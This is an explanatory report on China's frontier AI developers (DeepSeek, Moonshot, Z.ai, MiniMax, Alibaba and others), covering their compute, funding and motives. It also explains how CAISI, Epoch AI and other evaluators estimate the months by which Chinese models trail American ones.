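# What drives frontier AI in China: computing power, researchers and commercial incentives

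## China's frontier AI developers and the question of what drives them

China's frontier AI developers are the companies that build the country's most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability anyone has yet reached. As of December 2026, the leading models come largely from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. The Chinese field is far more crowded. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, estimates that dozens of Chinese companies have competitive models.

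Two releases set off the debate about these companies. In January 2025 DeepSeek, then a little-known firm from Hangzhou, released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. US technology stocks lost about $1 trillion amid fears that China could match American AI cheaply. In July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that the model's early results rivalled those of the best American systems and alarmed Washington.

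Chinese developers write a great deal about getting more out of fewer chips, and most of them sell access to their models at low prices. Observers disagree about why.

### What goes into a frontier model

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Training sets the parameters. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right tokens more probable. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Inference means running the finished model for users, with the parameters fixed. A developer pays for a training run once, but for inference every time someone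 uses the model.

Both need compute, the processing capacity of specialised chips. The unit for counting it is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. By a common rule of thumb, generating a token takes about 2 FLOP for every parameter that the token passes through. Training takes about 6, because the algorithm also has to work out how to change each parameter:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters in use × tokens of training text

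Most large Chinese models are mixtures of experts, so only some of their parameters are in use for any one token. The network contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small component sends each token to only a few of them. MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, reports that its model M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters, of which 66 billion, or about 2.4%, are active for any one token. Generating a token with M4 takes roughly 130 billion operations, while a network of the same size without experts would need about 5.5 trillion. The design reduces arithmetic but not memory use, because the chips still have to store all 2.74 trillion parameters.

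The main training run is only part of what an AI developer spends on computing. Reinforcement learning and evaluation use 30–40% of MiniMax's research and development compute. Much of that work consists of running the model repeatedly, so cheaper inference also lowers the cost of research.

Compute is useless without researchers, who design the network and the training method and test their ideas in small experiments before a large training run. Researchers are scarce, and they change employers. DoNews' *字节Seed* collects reports that more than 70 people left the AI team of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in about a year, and that some 30 of them went to its rival Tencent. The third ingredient is data, which includes text and code from the web, tasks with answers that a grader can check, and sometimes the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Training on such outputs is called distillation.

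Frontier AI development also depends on funding, which differs greatly between China and the United States. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026) compares Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years with the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone.

Developers decide model by model whether to release the trained parameters, or weights. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and usually modify it. Companies often call such models "open source", but they normally keep the training data and much of the training code private. A developer that keeps the weights closed sells access over the internet and charges by the token. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes a policy under which DeepSeek can release a model that falls below the strongest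 existing open-weight model in areas of risk such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A model that matches or exceeds the strongest open-weight model needs further analysis and approval. If a model is at the global frontier in such an area, DeepSeek requires documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin before it publishes the weights.

### The developers

DeepSeek began as a side project at High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using mathematical models. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-founded the fund, which paid for the early work. DeepSeek's largest model is V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, but the smaller and newer V4.1-Flash has probably overtaken it as the company's leading model. China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026) gives V4.1-Flash's size as 552 billion parameters and reports DeepSeek's statement that it beat Kimi K3 and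 other domestic rivals on several tests of coding and computer work. DeepSeek's release list shows a revised version on 17 October 2026.

Moonshot AI depends on private investment. It raised $3.5 billion in July 2026 at a valuation of $35 billion and was preparing to list in Hong Kong, according to *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026; the valuation in the title is in Singapore dollars). Its leading model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Franzen (2026) describes in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* as a further-trained version of K3 with three trillion parameters.

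Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, is a spin-off from Tsinghua University in Beijing, and its shares trade in Hong Kong. Its flagship model is GLM-5.4, which TechNode covered on 23 November in *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). In *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出*, a brief for the business outlet Yicai, 吕 (2026) reported that Z.ai's managers expected to launch GLM-5.5 in December. The new model would have about three trillion parameters, four times as many as the company's existing base model.

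MiniMax is also listed in Hong Kong. It released M4, its leading model, on 3 December 2026, when investors were worried that Chinese developers were running short of compute. Its share price rose by as much as 48%, according to Caixin's *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026).

The large technology groups can fund their models with income from their other businesses. Alibaba and Tencent have also each invested in the start-ups Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax, so they part-own companies that compete with their own AI teams.

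Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, owns the Qwen team. Qwen became known for open-weight models, but its latest flagship, Qwen4-Max, is closed. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reports that the model launched on 16 November and has 2.4 trillion parameters.

ByteDance is privately held, and its Seed team builds the models behind the Doubao chatbot. The company released version 2.1 of its Doubao Seed language model in June 2026, according to DoNews' *视频生成大模型 Seedance 2.5 将于 7 月初发布* (2026). It reorganized the team that August and may build a much larger model, with a reported 5 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026). Tencent, the listed group behind the messaging service WeChat, has its own model family, Hunyuan.

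Huawei, which is formally owned by its employees, builds models too, but it matters more as a chip supplier. US export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, and Huawei's Ascend line is the best-known domestic substitute. DeepSeek tuned V4 to run on Ascend chips. MiniMax runs M4 on Huawei's 950DT and on a chip from T-Head, Alibaba's chip subsidiary. According to Gul, the food-delivery company Meituan went further and trained LongCat 2.0 without any hardware from Nvidia, the dominant American chip designer.

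### Three aims and one stock of chips

Commentary on these companies tends to conflate three aims, which are efficiency, progress and profitability. Efficiency is capability per unit of compute or money. For instance, on Alibaba's internal test of office work, the average cost of a task fell from $4.43 with the previous flagship to $1.67 with Qwen4-Max, which is a gain in efficiency if the quality of the work held up. Progress is a rise in the best capability reached, whatever it costs. Profitability is revenue in excess of costs.

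The aims conflict because chips serving paying customers cannot run experiments. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips and uses 7,000 of them to serve customers, which leaves 3,000 for researchers. If managers move another 2,000 chips to research, the company may get a better model next year, but it will turn customers away this month. DeepSeek ran into this limit when it released V4 in April 2026. It acknowledged that it lacked the chips to offer V4-Pro to most customers, as Chris McGuire points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026).

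Efficiency eases the conflict. If engineers in the imaginary company halve the computation per request, the company can serve the same customers with 3,500 chips and free another 3,500. Managers can give the freed chips to the researchers, sell more access or cut prices. Efficient engineering is therefore a poor guide to a company's ultimate goal, since it would help with either progress or profit.

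A developer that releases an open-weight model gives up some income in return for wider use, because anyone with enough hardware can host the model and keep the revenue.

### Four explanations

The scarcity explanation is that Chinese developers prize efficiency because they cannot get enough chips. MiniMax subtitled its announcement of M4 "The Intelligence Frontier Under Compute Constraints" and wrote that these constraints make very large models especially hard to train. McGuire, who wants tighter export controls, says American limits on China's compute helped produce a US lead of about seven months.

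Others point first to commercial pressure. Gul describes Chinese companies as "competing as ferociously with one another as with their overseas rivals". In this view, low prices and limited capital would force developers to economise even if chips were plentiful, because a company with high costs would lose its customers or run out of money.

The state-direction explanation attributes frontier AI in China mainly to government policy, which steers companies towards adoption, self-reliance and open release. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026), Chan told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use and are not aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) says that open models make it cheap to deploy AI in factories and logistics, and that China's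 open-model strategy and manufacturing strength reinforce each other.

The follower explanation rests on the fact that reproducing a result costs less than achieving it first. A follower knows which results are within reach and can skip many of the leader's failed experiments. McGuire argues that distillation, or training on the outputs of American models, has also saved DeepSeek hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in research costs.

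All four explanations can be partly true. McGuire holds two of them, scarcity and following, and Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese priorities to "both industry constraints and Beijing's policy focus". The same fact can also fit several explanations. DeepSeek tuned V4 for Huawei's chips, which a company short of Nvidia chips would have good reason to do, but so would a company following official guidance. McGuire mentions reports that Beijing directed the work. The disagreement is over how much each cause contributes, and it is clearest when circumstances change. A developer that obtains plenty of chips should put less effort into saving them if scarcity matters most, but should keep economising if competition matters most.

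Several kinds of evidence are available. Capability tests measure how close Chinese models come to the frontier, and estimates of computing power show what their developers had to work with. Technical reports document the engineering, though companies choose what to include. American developers' records of misuse offer evidence about distillation, while research papers and researchers' careers help trace where ideas and people come from. Company accounts show how the developers spend their money. Public statements by executives and officials are the most direct evidence of motive but also the easiest to shape for an audience, so they deserve the most weight when they match a company's spending and its use of chips.

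## Capability tests by outside evaluators

Evaluators measure a model's capability with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks whose results a computer can usually check. Developers publish benchmark scores with almost every release, but they choose which tests to report and how to run them, and these choices can make a model look months more or less advanced. DeepSeek's own scores for V4-Pro, released in April 2026, showed it matching American systems that were about two months old. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre within the Department of Commerce, ran its own tests and found V4-Pro to be about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026).

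Both numbers are estimates of capability lag, the number of months since the leading models were as capable as the follower's best model is now. To estimate it, an evaluator has to place models from different dates on one scale, and no single benchmark stays useful long enough for that.

### How evaluators put many benchmarks on one scale

A benchmark separates models only within a limited range of ability. If it is far too hard or far too easy, every model scores near zero or near 100%. Averaging several benchmarks does not help much, because models have taken different tests and a plain average would favour those that took the easier ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks but has only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairs.

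Item response theory gets around this by estimating the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. Psychologists developed it for human exams, and CAISI applies it by treating each model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question. In the simple version that CAISI uses, the chance that a model solves a task is

P(success) = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

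Here θ is the AI model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the AI model succeeds half the time. If θ is one unit higher than δ, it succeeds 73% of the time, and if θ is one unit lower, 27%. Statistical software searches for the values of θ and δ that best fit the record of successes and failures. Statisticians call this a one-parameter model because it describes each task by a single number, its difficulty.

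The method can compare two models that have never taken the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests. Suppose the tasks within each test are equally hard, and model A solves half of an old test while model B solves half of a new one. A third model, C, solves 80% of the old test and 20% of the new. C's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are 4 to 1 on an old task and 1 to 4 on a new one, so the new tasks are harder by a factor of 16 in the odds. Since A and B each solve half of their own test, B's odds of solving any given task must be 16 times A's.

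The formula implies that a model's odds of success on a task equal e^(θ − δ), so a given difference in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI reports ability in points, scaled like chess Elo ratings so that a 400-point difference multiplies the odds by ten. The constant factor is a strong assumption, and a model that is excellent at mathematics but poor at hacking violates it. Its single score will then be a compromise between the two abilities.

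Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes the best-known alternative, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index works from a model's score on a whole benchmark and not from its result on each task. It also fits two numbers for each benchmark instead of one:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α, reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If all the tasks are about equally hard, the slope is steep, and scores rise from near zero to near 100% over a small range of capability. A benchmark that mixes easy and very hard tasks has a gentle slope, so a model has to improve much more to gain the same number of percentage points.

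Only the difference between C and D enters the formula, so the zero point is arbitrary, and so is the size of a unit. Epoch fixes both by assigning set scores to two models. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers test AI, lists these scores as 130 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (released in June 2024) and 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025). Epoch points and CAISI points are therefore quite different quantities.

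A single number summarises the data reasonably well. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the fit by Ho and colleagues accounts for 71% of the variation on average. The exceptions suggest specialisation: Anthropic's models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and several of them did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that involves images. The difficulty estimates are least reliable for the newest benchmarks, where few models have scored well. Ho and colleagues think their method makes these benchmarks look somewhat harder than they are.

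### What CAISI found about DeepSeek V4-Pro

CAISI downloads open-weight models and runs them on its own rented servers. For V4-Pro it used the settings that DeepSeek recommends, with the longest available reasoning. It chose nine benchmarks in five domains:

| Domain | Benchmark | V4-Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% (partly estimated) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
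| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 46% | no result | 63% | 79% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
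| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 92% | 94% | 99% |
| **Overall ability (points)** | | **800** | **749** | **999** | **1,260** |

GPT-5.5 and the smaller, cheaper GPT-5.4 mini are OpenAI models, and Opus 4.6 is Anthropic's. The mathematics tests consist of advanced high-school competition problems. GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice exam in graduate-level science, and FrontierScience draws on science olympiads and research problems. In SWE-Bench Verified, a model fixes reported bugs in real software projects. In PortBench, it translates a working program from one programming language to another. The score is the share of hidden tests that the new program passes. CTF-Archive-Diamond contains 285 difficult hacking challenges.

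In the hacking and programming tests, the model works as an agent: it issues a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. CAISI ran every model in the same simple agent program and capped the text each could process, at 1 million weighted tokens for PortBench and the hacking challenges and 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), tokens the model writes count in full, while unique input tokens count at 23%, with a further 2% for all input, so rereading earlier text adds little towards the cap. The caps keep a model from winning simply by working longer. They could also disadvantage a cheap model, since a customer might buy many more V4-Pro tokens than GPT-5.5 tokens for the same money.

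When CAISI fitted the overall scores, it weighted all domains equally, and all benchmarks equally within each domain. On the nine tests alone, CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 therefore each count for a fifth of the total, PortBench for a tenth, and each mathematics test for a fifteenth.

V4-Pro scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4-Pro's. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time (odds of 14 to 1). On a harder task that V4-Pro solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 61% of the time. CAISI gives each score a margin of 28 points either way. If the two errors are independent, the true factor is probably between 11 and 18.

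A factor of 14 in the odds would raise a 50% success rate to 93% on tasks of equal difficulty. No single benchmark in the table has a gap like that, because each mixes tasks of different difficulty. If V4-Pro solved half of a benchmark's tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, it would score 50%. GPT-5.5 would solve 99% of the first half and 61% of the second, and score 80%. CAISI found roughly this gap on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2.

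The eight-month lag comes from CAISI's judgment that V4-Pro performed similarly to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. CAISI also plotted the trend of each country's best models over time, using a larger set of 16 benchmarks and 35 models, and again found the Chinese models roughly eight months behind the American ones.

### Why the gap is small on some tests and large on others

V4-Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics and came within five or six points of it in science. It scored 44% on PortBench, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5, and 46% on ARC-AGI-2, a collection of abstract puzzles, compared with 79%. These last two are the held-out benchmarks in the set, meaning their owners keep the questions private. CAISI owns PortBench, and the ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-2. The foundation calls the portion CAISI used "semi-private" because a few outside parties may have seen the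 tasks.

Evaluators value held-out tests because published questions, sometimes with their answers, tend to end up in training data. A high score may then reflect memory more than skill. Even without such leaks, a developer can train a model on thousands of problems that closely resemble a famous test. These risks alone don't show that V4-Pro's good public scores are inflated, or that the held-out tests give its true level.

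The table supports that conclusion less well than it first appears to. The mathematics tests are now too easy to separate strong models, since even GPT-5.4 mini scores 90% or more on all three. They would show near-parity whether or not anyone had trained on them. V4-Pro also did badly on the hacking challenges, even though they are public. GPT-5.4 mini scored 73% on SWE-Bench Verified and 41% on PortBench, close to V4-Pro's 74% and 44%. If a drop between the public and the private programming test were a sign of training to the test, the same would be true of OpenAI's small model.

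A simpler reading is that V4-Pro is about as good as the best American models at problems with a short, checkable answer and clearly worse at long tasks and unfamiliar puzzles. Training on public tests may explain part of the difference, though it is impossible to tell how much from these scores. The hacking result is also somewhat uncertain because CAISI ran V4-Pro on only some of the challenges and used the statistical model to estimate its score on the full set.

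### From DeepSeek V3.1 to GLM-5.2

The evaluation of V4-Pro was the third stage in a series of tests that CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began in 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published that September, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, including some for security and censorship. The best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1, the strongest of the three, on almost every test and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity.

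In November 2025 CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and found that it was the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. It scored 93% on competition mathematics problems, compared with 92% for GPT-5, but only 40% on Cybench, a collection of hacking challenges, where GPT-5 scored 74%. V4-Pro showed the same pattern six months later.

By July 2026 the estimated lag had shrunk to six months. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025. In cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Z.ai had rated GLM-5.2 between two newer Anthropic models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, in programming. CAISI disagreed, because GLM-5.2 scored well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

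The fall from eight months to six may partly reflect a change in CAISI's tests. CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which V4-Pro had lagged badly, and added ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. On the benchmarks used for both models, GLM-5.2 was hardly better than V4-Pro. It gained about a point on each of the two science tests and two points on SWE-Bench Verified, and lost two on PortBench (42% against 44%), all within the margin of error. Only the hacking challenges showed a larger gain, from 32% to 39%, and the 32% figure is partly estimated.

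Outside tests support a real narrowing of the gap between open-weight and closed models, at least in cybersecurity. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute compared open-weight models, including GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, with the best closed ones and found that the gap in cyber skills had shrunk during 2026.

### The Epoch series

Epoch AI covers a longer period than CAISI and applies one method throughout. It found that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with lags ranging from four to 14 months.

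For each day in the series, Epoch takes the score of the best Chinese model available and counts the time since the leading American model last had the same score or a lower one. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. It then averages the daily results. The maximum of 14 months dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

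That series ends in December 2025, when no Chinese model had yet surpassed OpenAI's o3, from April 2025. Epoch AI has since published scores as of 1 September 2026, and in these Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passed o3 in January 2026. The table gives the best-scoring model from each of the five Chinese developers with 2026 releases in the data and, for comparison, the highest-scoring American one:

| Developer | Model | Released (2026) | Score | 90% interval |
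|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | July | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | August | 156.4 | 154.6–158.3 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro, August revision | August | 155.2 | 153.5–157.2 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | June | 152.0 | 150.2–154.0 |
| MiniMax | M3 | June | 147.8 | 143.4–150.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The top three Chinese models score so close together that their order means little. Claude Fable 5 is about five points ahead of Kimi K3. The best score in the world had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points correspond to four to five months of progress. The uncertainty in Kimi K3's score alone amounts to about two months in either direction, so the data are too imprecise to estimate the lag to the nearest month.

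These scores go out of date quickly. The original April version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 149.2, and the August revision scored six points more, a gain that took the world's leading models about five months on average. The scores also predate Qwen4-Max, GLM-5.4, MiniMax M4 and the autumn's American releases. The data include no models from ByteDance or Tencent, so the index may miss a strong Chinese model.

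Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, which is consistent with the September scores. The leading open-weight models in that period were Chinese, but the comparison does not include Alibaba's closed models.

Epoch and CAISI agree closely on V4-Pro, the model that is easiest to compare directly. Epoch gave its April version 149.2 points, almost level with GPT-5 at 150, and CAISI had also matched it with GPT-5. The two results are not fully independent because both use GPQA-Diamond and SWE-Bench Verified. But Epoch had no access to PortBench, CAISI's private programming test, so that test cannot be the only reason CAISI matched V4-Pro with GPT-5.

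### Objections to CAISI's tests

CAISI works for a government that wants American AI to win. When the first DeepSeek report came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The centre has since changed its name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among its duties evaluating "adversary" systems and working to ensure American dominance of international standards. An evaluator with this mandate could favour American models without falsifying scores, by choosing tests on which they do well.

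CAISI's main reply is that it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not select any based on results. If so, it cannot have searched for tests that V4-Pro would fail. However, the commitment does not explain why CAISI picked those domains, and it does not make the May and July reports comparable.

CAISI's conclusions are better evidence of its good faith. It called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release, and found it comparable to an American model released only six months earlier. In 2025 it found DeepSeek's models more expensive than a comparable American one, but in 2026 it found V4-Pro cheaper on most tests. CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, assessed Kimi K3 together in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Epoch has some ties to the American industry, since Google DeepMind funded the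 paper behind Epoch's index and employs two of the paper's five authors.

Private tests such as PortBench are harder to defend because outsiders cannot check them for faulty tasks or for features that happen to suit one company's models. Publishing the tasks would allow those checks, but developers could then train on them and the test would no longer be useful. CAISI has promised a detailed description of PortBench, which would help with some of these concerns.

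CAISI first checked that it was running the models properly by reproducing some of the developers' published results, because a badly configured copy of an open-weight model can perform much worse than the original. It used GPQA-Diamond for V4-Pro, and GPQA-Diamond and a mathematics test for GLM-5.2. In the mathematics tests, it also used a special prompt from Z.ai, without which GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower. These checks rule out a broken installation, but they are less informative about PortBench and the hacking challenges, where the result also depends on the agent program around the model. Chinese and American developers' own agent programs may get more out of their models than CAISI's generic one.

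For the July report, CAISI tested the leading American models with some of their safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not lower their scores. This is reasonable for measuring what a model can do, but it favors those models in the comparison because ordinary customers cannot buy the versions tested. In cybersecurity, where the safeguards matter most, customers may get less from the American models than the scores imply.

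The choice and weighting of domains probably affects the result more than any of this. GPT-5.5 leads V4-Pro by 20 percentage points when averaged over CAISI's five domains. If all nine tests counted equally, the lead would be 14 points, because the three mathematics tests would make up a third of the total instead of a fifth. But equal weights would give the most influence to tests that no longer distinguish strong models. The nine tests also omit translation, writing and image understanding, all of which many paying customers use. CAISI's emphasis on hard, unsaturated tests is the better choice for judging who is at the frontier, even though it shows a wider gap than many users would notice.

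## Why estimates of the gap range from weeks to months

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and commentators drew very different conclusions from its scores. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* declared America's commanding lead "gone". In October, 佘 (2026) wrote in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that K3 had cut the lag behind the best closed models from more than a year to about four months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) put the lag at roughly five months and concluded that China had not caught up.

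All three were discussing the same model. They relied on different tests, and they did not all count the months in the same way.

### Kimi K3's uneven results

Axios relied mainly on Arena, a website where people compare the work of two models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into Elo ratings. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, as on CAISI's scale, but these are the odds of winning a vote rather than solving a task.

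K3 was rated 1,679 in Arena's vote on front-end coding, which means building the visible part of a website. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* lists 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 1,618 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 was the first Chinese model to lead this ranking. Its 48-point lead over Fable 5 means voters should prefer K3's page about 57% of the time.

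K3 also did well on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. The index was at the time a weighted average of results on nine benchmarks. K3 scored 57 points, which put it third (Artificial Analysis, 2026). According to The Decoder, Fable 5 had 60, GPT-5.6 Sol 59 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 56.

scaling01 objects that agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of this index, and that it takes no account of how difficult each benchmark is. In scaling01's view it is a good guide to everyday usefulness and a poor one to general ability. An average can also hide a step backwards. In a test of factual knowledge, K3 answered 46% of the questions correctly, up from 33% for its predecessor K2.6, but its hallucination rate rose from 39% to 51%.

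K3 was far behind in research mathematics. In Epoch AI's tests, it solved about 39% of Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath collection of expert-level problems, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models solve close to 90%. K3 was also weak in cybersecurity. UK AISI and CAISI measured its score on ExploitBench at 32%, above GLM-5.2's 24%. But K3 reached the benchmark's top level on none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest American models reached it on 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5.

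Moonshot's launch results for K3 covered 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent work, none tested cybersecurity, and none seriously tested advanced mathematics. Outside testers found K3 furthest behind in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics.

Even within one field, the lag depends on the kind of task. In the British cybersecurity tests that Clark describes, GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on narrow tasks, as it was in CAISI's tests. On the simulated network attack, where a model has to chain many steps, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

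### Looking back and looking ahead

"Six months behind" can mean two things. The backward-looking gap, the capability lag that CAISI and Epoch measure, is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The two are equal only if both sides improve at the same pace. Suppose the leader is 6 points ahead and gains 18 points a year, while the follower gains 12. The leader was at the follower's level four months ago (6/18 of a year), but the follower will need six months to reach the leader's present level (6/12 of a year).

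scaling01 calculated both for K3. For the backward-looking gap, the first step was to find the American models that scored just below and just above it. On the Artificial Analysis index these were Opus 4.8, launched 49 days before K3, and Fable 5, launched 37 days before. That puts the lag between 1.2 and 1.6 months. The same procedure with a preliminary Epoch score, which scaling01 computed from the first available benchmark results, gave 4.4 to 5.3 months.

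A second method fits a line through each country's best models and measures the horizontal distance between the lines. scaling01 prefers this method because it doesn't depend on the timing of individual releases, though it can hide a real break in the trend.

| Measure | K3's position | Lag when K3 came out |
|---|---|---|
| Arena front-end votes | ahead of every American model | none |
| Artificial Analysis index | between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | 1.2–1.6 months |
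| Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | | 2.9 months |
| Preliminary Epoch score | between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Preliminary Epoch score, trend lines | | 6.1 months |
| FrontierMath | below GPT-5.2 Pro | more than 7 months |

The forward-looking estimate was much longer. scaling01 used Mythos Preview as the target, which Anthropic had announced in April 2026 without releasing it to the public. Anthropic had published a score only on its own version of the Epoch index, so scaling01 estimated an equivalent score of 161 points. On the existing trend, Chinese models would reach that level in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement, though uncertainty in the trend makes any date from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027 plausible.

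Forecasts of whether Chinese models would overtake American ones also depended on the index. The Artificial Analysis scores implied they would in late 2027, while the Epoch scores implied they would never catch up. Both forecasts relied on a handful of releases from each country, which is too little data to support either.

The preliminary Epoch score was close to the official one. scaling01 first converted K3's Artificial Analysis result into Epoch points, which gave 158.3, and then computed 155.5 directly from benchmark results, with a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2. Epoch's official score, as of 1 September, was 157.3. Epoch recalculates all scores together when new results arrive, and Fable 5 rose by more than K3, from 160 in July to 162.5, so the gap between them widened from 4.5 points to 5.2. K3's extra 1.8 points therefore don't mean that its lag was a month and a half shorter.

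The best-supported estimate of the gap in general capability in July is therefore four to six months. Axios was right that K3 had caught up in a kind of work that many customers pay for, but a vote on web pages cannot show that the overall lead was gone.

### Converting points into months

Analysts who agree on every score can still report different lags. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months, with an average gap of 8 points. But Epoch also measured the leading score rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points take about seven months. Epoch compared the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

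None of these figures is a mistake. The leading score rises in jumps, with flat stretches in between, and a rule for computing lag has to decide where in a flat stretch to start counting. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, from 20 April 2026, is a good example. It scored 151.6 in Epoch's May data, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). There are at least three defensible answers to how far behind it was:

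- Counting from Gemini 3 Pro, the later model that was already better, gives five months.
- Counting from GPT-5, the earlier model that was not quite as good, gives more than eight.
- GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out three days after K2.6, scored 159.4. Dividing the difference of 7.8 points by 14 points a year gives between six and seven months.

Epoch's rule for its series on Chinese models is close to the first method, which gives the shortest lag. If Epoch treated open-weight models the same way, that would explain much of the difference between the four-month and seven-month estimates.

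Estimates also depend on their date, because a follower's lag grows by a day every day until it releases something new. Analysts published most estimates for K3 in the week of its release, when the lag was shortest. Epoch's long-run average of seven months for Chinese models includes the time between releases, so it should be longer than a release-day estimate even if the gap hasn't narrowed.

### The AI Index and its 2.7%

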